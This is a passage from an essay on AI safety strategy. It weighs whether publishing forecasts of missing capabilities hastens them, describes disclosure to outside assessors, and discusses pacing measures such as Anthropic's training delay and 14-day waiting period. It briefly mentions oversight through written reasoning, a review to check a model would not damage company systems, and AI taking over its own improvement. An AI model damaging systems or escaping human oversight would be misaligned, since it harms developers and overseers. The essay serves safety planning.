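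These difficulties are a reason to prefer written notes over weight updates where the two work about equally well. People can read a model's notes, delete a bad one, and give the same notes to a fresh copy to see their effect. People would likewise lose a means of oversight if models stopped writing out their reasoning.

### Does naming a missing component hasten its arrival?

All the safety work described so far is easier if researchers know what is coming. But a public list of missing components, or a good test for one, could also help people trying to build them.

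Whether publication is worthwhile depends largely on who already knows about the component. Suppose it would arrive in 24 months, but publishing an analysis of it would shorten that to 18. If safety researchers would otherwise have learned of it only on arrival, publication gives them 18 months to prepare instead of none. If they already knew, publication only cuts their preparation time from 24 months to 18.

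Continual learning is close to the second case, except that one more article about it is unlikely to make it arrive much sooner, because it has been at or near the top of many lists of missing components for over a year and Google has published working designs. An article about an obscure mechanism that somebody has just shown to work in small experiments would provide much more warning, but also much more help to rivals.

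What safety researchers publish also matters, because some publications help developers more than others. Naming an ability that models lack, as many past forecasts did without identifying the cause, gives developers little to build on. A benchmark gives them a target. Models nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its launch, though nobody has shown that the benchmark sped up progress. A working method helps developers most, but even the news that a method works can prompt rivals to search for it, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have done.

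Developers already act on this worry. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar arrangement, in which METR and three other organisations work inside the company under agreed rules for publication.

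Researchers can openly name missing abilities and publish rough results, while sharing details of promising mechanisms only with outside assessors and governments. This looks like the best compromise available, although it requires the public to trust people who have seen evidence it can't check. It also depends on companies telling the assessors early enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* asks any laboratory close to solving continual learning to give "some advance notice", but no framework described here specifically requires this.

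### Measures that work whatever arrives

Since forecasters have often named the wrong component, some safety work should not depend on their forecasts. Protecting model weights from theft is one example, because a thief could cheaply add later improvements, whichever ones turn out to matter.

Another option is to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more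 capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The waiting period has a precedent at Anthropic. Before staff began using Mythos Preview widely in February, the company held a 24-hour internal alignment review, its first of this kind, to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. Fourteen days allows much more thorough testing, although the rule restricts only capabilities research.

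These delays are short compared with the jumps they might have to offset. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, and six weeks is only a fifth of that. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would set Anthropic back substantially against its rivals, but it would benefit everyone else less if those rivals kept going. The same problem led the company to stop promising to act alone.

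Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

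Preparing for a particular component makes most sense when laboratories are already building it, because forecasts of such components have held up best and early versions exist for testing. For example, safety researchers could now measure how refusals change as small models update their own weights. The results might not carry over to large models, but they would at least have some tests that work and know which don't. For a component that nobody can describe, money is better spent on security, monitoring and gaining time.

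Even the general measures need a trigger. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when the company finishes training a new model, so a new scaffold or a better way of combining thousands of agents could make an old model more capable without any wait. A rule that started the wait whenever measured ability rose well above the trend would cover those cases too.
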